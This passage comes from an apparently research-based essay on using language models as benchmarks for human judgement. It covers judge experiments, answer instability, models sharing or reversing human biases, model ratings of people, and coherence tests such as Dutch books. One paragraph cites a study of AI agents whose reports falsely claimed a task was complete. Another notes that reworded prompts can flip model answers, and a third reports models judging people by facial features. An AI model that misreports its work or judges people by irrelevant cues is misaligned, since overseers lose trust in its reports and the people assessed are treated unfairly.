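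Among the older models, GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the state where both people lived, so it was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run. It was perfectly consistent but no more accurate than chance. GPT-4o made errors only in South Dakota. In 12 of the 21 wrong decisions that Posner and Saran examined, it relied on where the two people lived after the accident instead of at the time. Many of the human judges made the same mistake.

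### What the 100% measures

The score measures agreement with the answer that Klerman and Spamann chose. Their answer for Wyoming is hard to dispute, because the rule there is to apply the law of the place of the accident. Their answer for South Dakota is less secure, because the legal standard there lists several factors, including where the injury happened, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. According to an official comment, a shared home state is "likely" to have the most significant relationship, and two South Dakota precedents applied the law of the shared home state. Posner and Saran nevertheless doubt that a judge who weighs these factors and chooses the other state has made an error.

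This matters a lot for the comparison because 48 of the 61 judges received a South Dakota version. The judges who received a Wyoming version followed the law in 10 of 13 cases (77%). GPT-5 still did better, but on the undisputed part of the experiment its lead depends on three judges' decisions.

The 200 runs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they cover eight versions of a single dispute, and Posner and Saran accept that rerunning a model is more like questioning one person repeatedly than questioning 200 people. The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult, so they may do better in real cases.

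But some judges made mistakes that discretion doesn't excuse. Of the 26 who departed from the expected answer in South Dakota, 14 wrote that the two people lived in different states, because one had moved after the accident. The legal test depends on where they lived when the accident happened, so this is a mistake however much discretion the standard allows. A court that used GPT-5 to flag questionable decisions would have found these 14 errors, along with 12 decisions that may have been defensible.

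### Formalists and realists

Legal formalists hold that judges should reach the result that the legal materials require. Legal realists reply that judges also respond to morality, policy and the consequences of a ruling. Many realists think judges sometimes should, so in their view a judge who departs from the formal law may be doing the job well.

The results on the damages cap give the realists some support. If the judges had followed the law as the experimenters defined it, 46% would have applied the cap, but only 31% did. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation. Both judges who departed from the Wyoming rule to avoid the cap cited a public policy exception. The sample was too small to establish that judges are generally averse to caps, but the idea is plausible because 14 state supreme courts have struck down caps of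 this kind.

Posner and Saran also regard GPT-4o's resemblance to law students as a sign that it judged the war crimes appeal worse than the professional judges did. They argue that if rule-following made a good judge, students would be better at the job than professionals, yet few people would prefer to have students on the bench. This argument is only partly convincing. Students may be better at ignoring a defendant's charm and still be worse at everything else a judge does, and a benchmark only needs to be good at what it measures.

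Posner and Saran attribute the models' behaviour to the "official story" of judging in the training text, in which judges find the law and apply it. Judges tell this story in their opinions, and introductory textbooks repeat it. Developers may reinforce it by training models to respect the rule of law. In one test, Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide as a legal realist in the version of the case where precedent supported convicting the sympathetic defendant. It upheld the conviction every time, using moral and policy arguments to defend the precedent rather than depart from it.

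If this explanation is right, such a model is a benchmark based on how judges say they decide cases. That makes it useful for catching bias, because judges don't claim to favour likeable defendants. But it may also mark down a judge who departs from a rule for a good reason that official accounts of judging leave out.

The best reply to the realists is that judges disagreed with one another about identical cases. In the South Dakota versions, two randomly chosen judges who had read the same file would have disagreed between 33% and 54% of the time, depending on the version. The law and the woman's injuries were the same for both, so neither formalism nor a concern for justice explains why the outcome should depend on who heard the case. Aversion to the cap can't explain it either, because when both people lived in Nebraska, 9 of 25 judges applied the Kansas cap, against both the expected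 law and the wish to compensate the victim fully.

Legal systems don't tolerate open randomness. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) describes a Virginia judge who settled a custody dispute by tossing a coin. The state's supreme court removed the judge from the bench. A woman who gains or loses $500,000 depending on which judge is on duty is not much better off than the parents in that case.

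Posner and Saran partly defend judicial disagreement by arguing that a variety of outlooks may help the law adapt in a way that a single model can't. This works best when judges explain their disagreements, because higher courts and legislators can then respond. The defence doesn't justify differences that nobody can explain. A court could therefore reasonably ask a judge for reasons when a decision departs from a formalist model's, then assess those reasons. Treating the departure itself as an error would assume, without argument, that the realists are wrong.

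### Contracts with a known answer

A more basic problem is that nobody can look up the correct answer to most legal questions, and *Man and machine* describes the legal correctness of an opinion as intrinsically difficult to measure. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, worked around this for contracts. They took real signed agreements, hid a clause that the parties had negotiated, and asked readers to predict it from the rest of the document and a dispute to which the clause would apply, using the hidden clause as the correct answer.

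Ordinary readers identified the clause about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance, and experienced lawyers did so 59% of the time. Language models were right 88% of the time, and different models and prompts consistently produced the same answer. When Arbel and Hoffman changed other terms in the contracts, the models' predictions changed accordingly, so the models weren't just reproducing standard clauses.

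But Arbel and Hoffman attribute about two-thirds of the models' success to general expectations about how deals are structured. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal and right only about 60% of the time when it was unusual. They still did better than every group of people on unusual terms, so this isn't a reason to prefer unaided human guesses. However, the benchmark may not treat both parties equally, because if one party bargained hard for an unusual term, the models' errors will tend to favour the other.

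### Asking for facts or for verdicts

Applying a rule means deciding whether the facts meet its conditions. This suggests a seemingly neutral way to build a benchmark, in which people label only the facts and a program applies the rule, so the labelers don't have to judge anyone.

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) show that verdicts change depending on whether people are asked to identify facts or to judge if a rule was broken. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and a policy for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as a dog being large or looking aggressive. For each rule, they collected 2,000 pictures or pieces of text and had 20 people label every item in each of two conditions. In the first, people saw no rule and marked which of the three features were present, and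 the researchers counted a violation if any feature was marked. In the second, people read the rule and decided whether the item broke it.

People who labelled only the features produced more violations under all four rules, even though the two methods should logically agree. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Telling the people who labelled features about the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, didn't remove the difference.

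Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation. Suppose someone thinks there is a probability p that a dog counts as aggressive. A wrong accusation has a cost c₁ and a missed violation has a cost c₀. Declaring a violation has an expected cost of (1 − p)c₁, and staying silent has an expected cost of pc₀, so it makes sense to declare a violation only when

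p > c₁ / (c₁ + c₀).

If the question is purely factual and both errors seem equally bad, the threshold is one half. If a wrong accusation seems twice as bad as a missed violation, the threshold rises to two-thirds. Someone who is 60% sure will then label the dog "aggressive" but decline to say that its owner broke the rule. This explanation is still a hypothesis. Zewe reports in *Study*, an MIT news article, that the researchers hadn't tested why the gap arises and still wanted to repeat the work with experts such as lawyers.

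Models trained on the factual labels learned the harsher standard. They predicted people's verdicts less accurately and were more likely to report violations where people saw none. Accuracy fell by as much as it did when the researchers corrupted 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarded 50% to 95% of the data. For online comments, switching to verdict labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while moving to a larger model improved it by only 2.1%. The experiment shows that a benchmark can be harsher than people without anyone intending it, but it used small, specialised image and text models, so it doesn't show that today's language models are too harsh.

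Suppose 60 of 100 people call a dog aggressive when asked only about the dog, but only 40 would say its owner broke a building's rule against aggressive dogs. A model trained on the first answers reports a violation. A building manager who lets the owner off then looks too lenient, although most people who had read the rule would have done the same.

Balagopalan and colleagues treat the direct verdicts as correct because they want models to reproduce human judgement. A strict formalist could reply that the extra leniency is itself a bias and that the factual labels apply the rule as written. That argument is reasonable for a rule with a precise condition, such as a weight limit for dogs, but weaker for a word like "aggressive", because there is no exact fact for the lenient readers to get wrong.

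### The same question, asked again

The case for language models as benchmarks rests largely on consistency, so it would be weaker if a model gave different answers to the same legal question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested whether models do this, using 500 US federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one. They had OpenAI's o1 model change the names and summarise the facts and each side's best arguments. They then asked three models each question 20 times, using the settings that should have made the answers most repeatable.

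When asked the same questions repeatedly, Claude 3.5 gave inconsistent answers about who should win on 10.6% of them, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. In a smaller test of o1, whose settings allowed less control, the figure was 28%. A legal expert who compared contradictory answers from the same model found no unsound analysis in them, only differences in the weight given to each argument. Real judges had also disagreed about these cases, so the instability partly reflects how close the questions were. Still, someone judged against a single answer would not know that another run might have favored the other side.

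Models can also change their answers when a question is reworded. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes, each with the question worded in nine ways. The variants included asking "no or yes" instead of "yes or no" and asking whether the customer was not covered. Small changes like these could reverse the answer, so a lawyer could try different wordings until one gave the desired result. The models' answers were also at best moderately correlated with those of ordinary people. However, most of the models were small or are now old, and Posner and Saran found that GPT-5 still followed the law every time when they changed their prompt.

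Tests of models from 2026 suggest that instability has become less common but hasn't gone away. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 30 questions about contracts three times under each of several sets of conditions. Its repeated answers disagreed 6 times out of a possible 90 under one set of conditions and 9 out of 90 under another. Outside law, *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that leading models changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts when asked the same question again. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 reports by AI agents eight times each and gave the same verdict all eight times on 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were over whether a report had falsely claimed to be complete or merely failed to mention a gap, a kind of distinction that lawyers also argue about.

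Models' judgments are still much less stable in close cases. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) had a language model compare answers from two AI systems of nearly equal quality, and 21.2% of the outcomes changed when the researchers reran the same test. Nobody seems to have repeated the test of split appeals on the latest models, so their instability on very hard legal questions is unknown.

Variation between runs is easy to deal with by repeating the question and taking the majority answer. If a model favours one side in 70% of runs, the majority of 21 runs will favour that side about 97% of the time. A careful user would also report the 70%, because it shows that the case is close and that a judge who decides the other way is not obviously wrong. They would also reword the question, since repeating one wording can't show whether another would give a different answer.

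Neither precaution catches an error that the model makes every time. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Gemini 3.5 Flash answered each of the 30 contract questions 12 times in all, across four sets of conditions. It gave the same answer all 12 times on 25 questions, and four of those 25 answers were wrong.

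## Evidence that language models share human biases

A language model that makes the same mistake every time can still be a useful check on judges if the judges don't make that mistake too. Critics argue that judges often do, because the model learned many of its mistakes from people. For example, if the model neglects base rates, a judge who also neglects them will pass the check, and a judge who weighs them properly will appear to be wrong.

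The most direct way to test this is to give models the questions that psychologists used to find biases in people.

### Sixteen classic questions

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a paper they revised in January 2026, put sixteen such questions to twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They asked each model each question 100 times. One question, based on a 1979 experiment by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, has two parts:

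- On top of everything you own, you receive $1,000. You must then choose between a 50% chance of winning another $1,000 (and otherwise nothing) and a certain gain of $500.
- On top of everything you own, you receive $2,000. You must then choose between a 50% chance of losing $1,000 (and otherwise nothing) and a certain loss of $500.

In both parts, the sure option leaves you $1,500 richer, and the gamble leaves you either $1,000 or $2,000 richer with equal probability. The two choices differ only in wording, but most people take the sure $500 in the first part and gamble in the second.

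Bini and colleagues classed each answer as "rational" if it fit standard economic theory, "human-like" if it was irrational in the way most people are, and "other" if it was neither. For this question, the rational answer is to take the sure option both times. This is a little strict, since someone who enjoys risk could sensibly gamble both times and would be classed as "other", but it hardly affects the result. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the human-like pair of answers in all 100 runs, even though both parts appeared in the same prompt. Llama 3 70B took the sure option both times in all 100.

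Six of the questions are about preferences, such as how a person weighs gains against losses, or money now against money later. The other ten are about beliefs, such as how much a small sample proves, and logic or probability theory can settle most of them. The table shows how many questions had most of a model's answers in each group.

| Model | Human-like on preferences (of 6) | Rational on beliefs (of 10) |
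|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Smaller and older models tended to do the opposite. Claude 2 was human-like on only one of the six preference questions, and the small Claude 3 Haiku on three. Gemini 1.0 Pro was right on two of the ten belief questions, and the small Gemini 1.5 Flash on five. So as models improved, they became more rational in their beliefs but less rational in their preferences. Bini and colleagues guess that training on human ratings made the preferences more human, and that more data and computing power made the beliefs more rational.

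A bail decision involves both a belief about how likely the defendant is to miss court and a preference about how bad a missed court date is compared with time in jail. On this evidence, a large model would be a safer check on a judge's estimate of the risk than on the decision to jail.

The belief questions may make the models look less biased than they are, though, because textbooks have printed them alongside the correct answers for decades. Bini and colleagues also used a forecasting task with freshly generated numbers. Each number in a series was a fixed fraction of the previous one plus random noise. If the fraction is 0.2 and the latest number is 50, the best forecast of the next is 10. People tend to forecast as if the fraction were larger, so they might say 30. The small models made this error too, while the large ones were about right when forecasting one step ahead.

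When the large models forecast five steps ahead, they also overestimated how much would carry over, and people's forecasts likewise get worse the further ahead they look. Telling the large models the formula behind the series made even their one-step forecasts more biased, although the same information makes no difference to people. Anyone using a model to check whether analysts expect a good year to last too long would therefore need to be careful, because the model could well share the error at the horizons where it matters most.

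Bini and colleagues reduced these biases only slightly by asking the models to think of themselves as rational investors, which raised the share of rational answers by 4.3% on preferences and 3.3% on beliefs. Adding a four-step procedure for working out the best choice didn't help. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described, cut rational answers to three questions about gambles by about 29% and increased human-like ones by about 20%. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, similarly found that models copied loss aversion from text that called it a bias. Users therefore can't assume that a model that describes a bias correctly is free of it.

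### Reasoning models and direct answers

Bini and colleagues tested only models from 2024 or earlier. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested 20 models, many of them newer, and 360 people on choices between gambles. They measured how closely the models' and people's choices correlated with those of an imaginary chooser who always takes the option with the higher average payoff. A correlation of 1 means that the choices vary across the questions exactly as this chooser's do.

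Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with the ideal chooser at between 0.86 and 1. Conversational models, which answer without long deliberation, stayed below 0.5, and people reached 0.14. Neither kind of model was much like people, since the highest correlation between any leading model and the human participants was 0.42. Changing the wording from gains to losses had little effect on the reasoning models but affected the conversational models considerably more than people.

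Training in mathematics seems to explain much of the difference. Ge and colleagues compared open models that share a base but differ in later training, and the versions trained for mathematical reasoning consistently came closer to the ideal chooser. This is the best evidence so far that a model need not reproduce the biases in its training text.

This result comes from only three basic pairs of gambles, which Ge and colleagues chose to resemble gambles in which people depart from the ideal. Average payoff is also a debatable standard, because giving up a little of it for safety isn't necessarily an error. The models did best when the question stated the odds. When Ge and colleagues gave a list of past outcomes instead, all the models moved towards the human pattern, the reasoning models modestly and the conversational ones dramatically. Judges and managers usually work from past outcomes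 too, so a test that states the odds probably makes a model look more independent of human habits than it would be in practice.

Many users also want a quick answer and leave extended deliberation off. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) had six models answer four scenarios directly, each worded once in terms of gains and once in terms of losses. In one scenario, an outbreak threatens 600 people. The safe programme saves 200 for certain, while the risky one has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. The loss version describes the same safe programme as letting 400 people die for certain.

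| Model | Chose safe option, gain wording | Chose safe option, loss wording | Gap in points | Gap after reading four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

(The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.) For the last column, the models first chose four of seven information cards to read, on topics such as cost, timing and reliability. This shrank the gap for most models, but it isn't clear that the extra information made them less sensitive to wording. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, which gave the models a good reason to choose the safe option in either version.

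Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the scenarios to 198 students. Among those who read no more than one card before choosing, the gap was 19 points, smaller than any of the models' gaps without cards. The comparison is rough, because the students always saw the gain-worded scenarios first, and the two sets of scenarios covered different topics. But Ge and colleagues also found conversational models to be more sensitive to wording than people are. If so, a model can exaggerate the human bias, and the people who agree with it on a case worded as a loss will tend to be those whom the wording swayed most.

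### Biases that run the other way

Kraishan, whose test of managerial decisions found that reasoning models were no less biased than others, also checked whether each bias ran in the human direction. Of the six biases he tested, only anchoring did, and it was very strong. Framing reliably shifted the models in the opposite direction to the one psychologists expect of people. Three more biases also leaned opposite to the human direction in all seven models, though this could be chance because he asked only five questions per bias.

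These results are hard to reconcile with Ge and colleagues' finding that framing barely affects reasoning models, especially as both studies included GPT-5.1. The difference is probably due to the tasks. Training in mathematics helps with a gamble because there is something to calculate, but there is little to calculate in a manager's choice on a scale from one to seven or eleven. Most judgements for which people want a benchmark are closer to the manager's choice.

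If a model has the opposite bias to people, comparing them with it still reveals the human bias but distorts its size. Suppose loss wording makes people 10 percentage points more likely to gamble and the model 10 points less likely. Compared with the model, people will seem swayed by 20 points, and someone unaffected by the wording will seem swayed by 10.

The anchoring result is more worrying for anyone who wants to use a model in court. If a prosecutor's demand pulls both the judge's sentence and the model's towards it, the two will agree, and comparing them won't reveal the bias. More deliberation didn't reduce the models' anchoring. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced it on all five questions, but a result like this would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

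### Counting biased answers

In the largest study of the subject, Knipper and colleagues tested 45 models for eight biases. They worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios with blanks for details such as jobs and percentages. They filled the blanks in each one in 25 ways and wrote each result at five levels of detail, which made 27,500 prompts. The models produced more than 2.8 million answers, and on average between 17.8% and 57.3% of a model's answers were consistent with a bias.

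The study doesn't show that models inherited these error rates from people, although critics of model benchmarks sometimes read the figures that way. The percentages describe only models, so they don't show how people would have answered the same prompts. Many of the scenarios also seem to offer only two or three answers, in which case a model guessing at random would give the biased one between a third and half of the time, even if it had learned no bias from people.

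Some of the answers counted as biased are also right. One example in the study introduces an electrician and a therapist, one wearing overalls and boots and the other a shirt and dress trousers. Knipper and colleagues count it as bias to pick the smartly dressed person as the therapist, on the grounds that either person is equally likely to be the therapist. But electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, so the clothes are evidence. If 40% of electricians and 2% of therapists wear overalls and boots, and 40% of therapists and 2% of electricians dress smartly, the smartly dressed person is almost certainly the therapist. This type of bias had some of the highest rates in the study.

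Other examples are clear errors. A model that chooses a surgeon with an 83% success rate over one with an 11% mortality rate has picked the worse surgeon because of how the figures were worded. The study also shows how uneven a single model can be. Microsoft's Phi-4 avoided confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) in 98.9% of its answers, but avoided overattribution (blaming someone's character for behaviour that circumstances could explain) in only 48.6%. Adding detail to the prompts reduced most biases, by up to 14.9%, but made overattribution worse by up to 8.8%. Overattribution is an especially serious fault in a model that judges people, and users may increase it by supplying a fuller case file.

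### Better decisions than people's

The main counter-evidence comes from *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave five models and 360 people three standard psychological tasks, reworded so the models couldn't rely on memory. In one, the player draws cards from four decks. Two decks pay well at first but are worse in the long run than the other two, which pay less. All five models did better than people, and four came close to the best known strategies.

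In another task, a coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and the player bets on the colour. OpenAI's o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 beat the human participants, GPT-4o matched them and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. Most of the models also outperformed people in the third task, where the player must work out a hidden rule for matching cards and the rule changes during play.

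The language models differed from people in how they chose, not just in how many mistakes they made. Li and colleagues fitted a psychological model to the choices in the deck task and found that the language models learned more from past outcomes than people did and stuck more firmly to whichever deck looked best. The two good decks pay the same on average, and people drew from both about equally, but each language model preferred one of them. Anyone who used such a model as a benchmark would count a person's draws from the other good deck as errors.

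The betting task raises a similar problem. When six boxes were red and four were blue, people bet only about a quarter of their points, and they bet more as the odds improved. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini bet around 90% whatever the odds. If a correct guess wins the amount bet and a wrong one loses it, each point bet on red earns an average of 0.2 points with six red boxes and 0.8 with nine, so betting heavily every time maximises the average score. But a person who bets less when the odds are nearly even may just dislike big losses, and comparing them with these models would make this look like poor judgement.

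Li and colleagues' study shows that a model trained on human text can make better decisions than people. But it supports using models as benchmarks only for tasks like these, in which the player has a score to maximise and either knows the odds or can learn them from feedback. Even if models don't copy every human bias, critics can argue that whether a model shares, exaggerates or reverses a given bias depends on the model, the task and the wording, and that users usually can't predict which it will do.

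### When the model assesses a person

Besides giving answers that a user can compare with a person's, a model can assess the person directly, for example by rating a colleague's reasoning. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in this role, in five experiments with more than 5,000 trials. They repeated experiments that Banaji and two colleagues had published on people in 2019.

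The first is about a man and a woman who work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The participant isn't told who has which job. They estimate the chance that the man is the doctor, then learn that one of the two has performed surgery and estimate again. They also estimate what share of doctors and of nurses perform surgery, so that the researchers can calculate what the second estimate should have been.

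Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that the man is the doctor, that 30% of doctors operate and that 2% of nurses do. If the man has operated, the chance that he is the doctor is

(0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.02) = 97%.

If the woman has operated, the chance that she is the doctor is

(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.02) = 87%.

Given the same evidence, the man is still more likely to be a doctor because he was more likely to be one to begin with. Both people and models gave second estimates close to what their own figures implied.

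In the last experiment, participants made the same kind of estimates about a pilot and a flight attendant. After some unrelated tasks, they read about a Person X, who had learned that a man and a woman had both performed surgery and said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. Participants rated this statement from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness. The median human ratings were 3 or 4. GPT-4o's medians were all 2, and Claude's were all 1. Claude gave a 1 for fairness and justness in every run.

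Vitali and Banaji call it "Bayesian hypocrisy" when participants condemn someone for a kind of reasoning they have just used themselves. They conclude that models have learned this pattern from people and show it more strongly.

The charge is fair for people but much weaker for the models, because in 99% to 100% of trials they estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. Replacing 2% with zero in the calculation above makes both answers 100%. By the models' own figures, then, anyone who has performed surgery is certainly a doctor, and Person X is wrong to think the man is more likely to be one. When Claude gave these figures first, it put the final chance at 100% for both men and women in all 210 runs. Vitali and Banaji reply that the same model had used gender in its own estimates minutes before condemning someone else for doing so. But the models had also treated talking to air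 traffic control as near-certain proof that someone was a pilot, so gender had little effect on their final estimates.

Another of the experiments is better evidence that the models were unfair. It replaced the surgery with carving a pig, putting out a fire or pouring concrete, and Person X said that a man who did this was more likely to be a butcher, firefighter or construction worker than a woman who did. Plenty of people who carve a pig aren't butchers, so the share of butchers who are men is relevant here. People rated these statements less harshly than the one about doctors, and their ratings for the construction worker weren't significantly negative. The models gave strongly negative ratings for all three jobs. The models' ratings also changed depending on whether the question mentioned the man or the woman first, while people's ratings did not.

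In another experiment, participants could give Person X up to 30 cents. Claude gave 15 cents when Person X had said the man and woman were equally likely to be doctors, and nothing when Person X had said the man was more likely. GPT-4o gave about 15 cents in both cases, even though it had rated the second Person X poorly.

Both models are now old, and newer ones may be more measured. But the experiments show a risk that tests with gambles can't reveal. A firm that had such a model review its forecasters would see low marks for accuracy whenever a sound estimate involved gender, and might conclude that the estimate was wrong. Nearly all of Claude's ratings were at the bottom of the scale, so they also couldn't distinguish a careful statistical remark from a contemptuous one.

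Models may also form a view of someone's character. A Hebrew University study, *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025), gave several models descriptions of people in five situations and measured how much trust the models expressed. In the main situation, which involved a senior manager, trust depended on how competent, benevolent and honest the model judged the person to be. The researchers also tested whether the person's age, gender and religion affected trust.

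Competence, benevolence and integrity are good reasons to trust someone, but they are also the reasons given in the research literature, which the researchers worried the models might be repeating. They therefore added four other situations and put those to people as well. Models may likewise have learned the official account of how judges decide. A model that follows the textbook theory of trust in a written exercise may use other cues when it has them. *Popular AI models use arbitrary facial features to predict criminality* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which popular chatbots relied on facial features to judge whether someone was trustworthy, competent or likely to commit crimes. Such a model would agree with a recruiter who had the same prejudice about faces.

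### Why the verdict seems impartial

A biased benchmark does more harm when people accept its verdicts uncritically, and there are reasons to think they often do. Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, argue that users experience chatbots as neutral and non-judgemental because no human seems to be on the other side. Their essay offers no new data but describes an experiment in which people compared ChatGPT's replies to 50 personal dilemmas with those of newspaper advice columnists. Participants rated ChatGPT's replies as more balanced, complete and helpful, but still preferred to take their own problems to a human.

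Bertina and Shakeri also draw on the economic concept of a credence good, something whose quality the buyer can't check even after using it. People judge such advice by surface features, such as fluent language and a confident tone. This is even more true of a verdict on someone's judgement. A judge who reads a model's verdict that a sentence was too lenient can't look up the right sentence, and the model's explanation will be just as fluent if the model shares the court's bias.

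Comparing a model with people can by itself make the model look fair. University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a YouGov survey of 11,000 people in eight European countries, which Florian Stoeckel and three colleagues designed. Respondents said how likely they thought they were to face discrimination from an AI system and from human recruiters in public-sector hiring. Half, chosen at random, considered the AI first, and the rest considered the humans first.

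Those who had thought about human recruiters first were less worried about the AI, while considering the AI first made people more critical of human recruiters. The order of two questions can't change how fair a hiring system is, so at least some of the AI's apparent fairness came from the comparison. Stoeckel warns that anyone who wants the public to accept an AI system could dwell on human failings instead of showing that the system is fair.

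Courts and firms that use a model as a benchmark are likely to cause this effect unintentionally. They usually adopt one because they have noticed that their judges or managers are inconsistent, so everyone involved is already thinking about human failings when they see the model's first output. Those failings may be real and serious, but they are not evidence of which direction the model errs in.

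## Formal criteria in place of a model

Another approach is to state a rule in advance, such as that the chances of rain and of no rain must add up to 1, and test both people and language models against it. This doesn't require a trusted model. A court doesn't need to know which way a model errs, because the model has to pass the same test as people. Because the rules don't come from records of human decisions, they can also expose mistakes that everybody makes.

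Some of these rules concern coherence (whether a set of judgements agree with one another), and others concern accuracy (whether a judgement matches the facts).

### Bets that lose whatever happens

Suppose someone says the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.6 and the chance of no rain is also 0.6. A bookmaker offers them two tickets, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. By their own figures each ticket is worth 60 cents, so they should be willing to buy both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so they get $1.00 back and lose 20 cents whether or not it rains. If they had said 0.4 and 0.4, the bookmaker could have bought both tickets from them for 80 cents and collected $1.00.

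Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using such bets to test AI systems, and relies on a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. He proved that nobody can make a Dutch book against a set of probabilities if, and only if, a single probability distribution fits all of them. Because of the "only if", someone who passes the test has passed every test of coherence that their answers allow, whereas a checklist of known biases can miss a bias that isn't on it.

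The conjunction rule follows from the same argument. Two things can't both happen more often than one of them does. If someone gives rain a chance of 0.3 and a thunderstorm with rain a chance of 0.4, the bookmaker sells them the thunderstorm ticket for 40 cents and buys the rain ticket from them for 30. Whenever the thunderstorm ticket pays out, the rain ticket does too, so the bookmaker keeps at least 10 cents.

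Another rule, invariance to wording, requires the same answer when only the description changes, so anyone swayed by a framing effect breaks it. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) lists a version of this rule among four requirements for a rational agent, along with logical consistency, orderly preferences and a basis in real information.

The betting argument assumes that people will buy and sell a ticket at the same price. A cautious person might pay up to 40 cents for the rain ticket but refuse to sell it for less than 60, and no bookmaker can exploit that. Most people also don't take bets from strangers. The argument is more useful for showing that someone's numbers conflict. The true chances of rain and no rain add up to 1, so if a person's figures add up to 1.2, at least one is wrong by 0.1 or more.

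### Coherent and badly wrong

Figures that fit together perfectly can still be far from the truth. The usual measure of accuracy for forecasts is the Brier score,

Brier score = average of (p − y)²,

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

Suppose it rains on eight days out of ten. Every day, Anna gives rain a chance of 0.8 and Ben gives it 0.2. Anna's squared error is 0.04 on each of the eight wet days and 0.64 on each of the two dry days, so her average is 0.16. Ben's average is 0.52. Cara also gives rain a chance of 0.8, but when asked separately for the chance of no rain, she says 0.3.

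| Forecaster | Rain | No rain | Coherent | Brier score, rain | Brier score, no rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.8 | 0.2 | Yes | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Cara | 0.8 | 0.3 | No | 0.16 | 0.17 |

A bookmaker can take a guaranteed 10 cents a day from Cara but not from Ben. But Ben will pay 80 cents for a no-rain ticket worth 20 cents on average, so he loses 60 cents a day in the long run. Cara's forecasts are therefore more useful to someone planning a picnic.

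The Brier score rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is zero only when q equals p. The second remains however good the forecaster is, and it accounts for all of Anna's 0.16. Brier scores are therefore only comparable when the forecasters answered the same questions. A person who predicts every day that it won't rain in a desert will score close to zero without any skill.

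De Finetti also showed that coherence is connected to accuracy. The squared errors of the person who said 0.6 and 0.6 add up to 0.52 whether or not it rains. If they move to 0.5 and 0.5, the total falls to 0.50, again in either case. Any incoherent set of probabilities can be improved this way, which is a reason to care about coherence that has nothing to do with money. However, only the total is guaranteed to improve. The same correction moves Cara to 0.75 and 0.25, which improves her forecast of no rain but worsens her forecast of rain, which was exactly right.

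Measuring accuracy also requires an outcome to compare with. There is no such outcome for a criminal sentence, and nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. In such cases, coherence may be the only formal test of belief available.

### Checking answers without knowing the truth

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned coherence into a practical test. They started with a question about a future event, had a language model write others that were logically linked to it, and put each one to the forecaster separately. They then checked whether the answers fitted together. Nobody has to wait for the event, so the researchers could even test forecasts for 2028. These are four of their ten checks:

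| Check | What the answers must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B) |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) |
| Evidence | P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B) |

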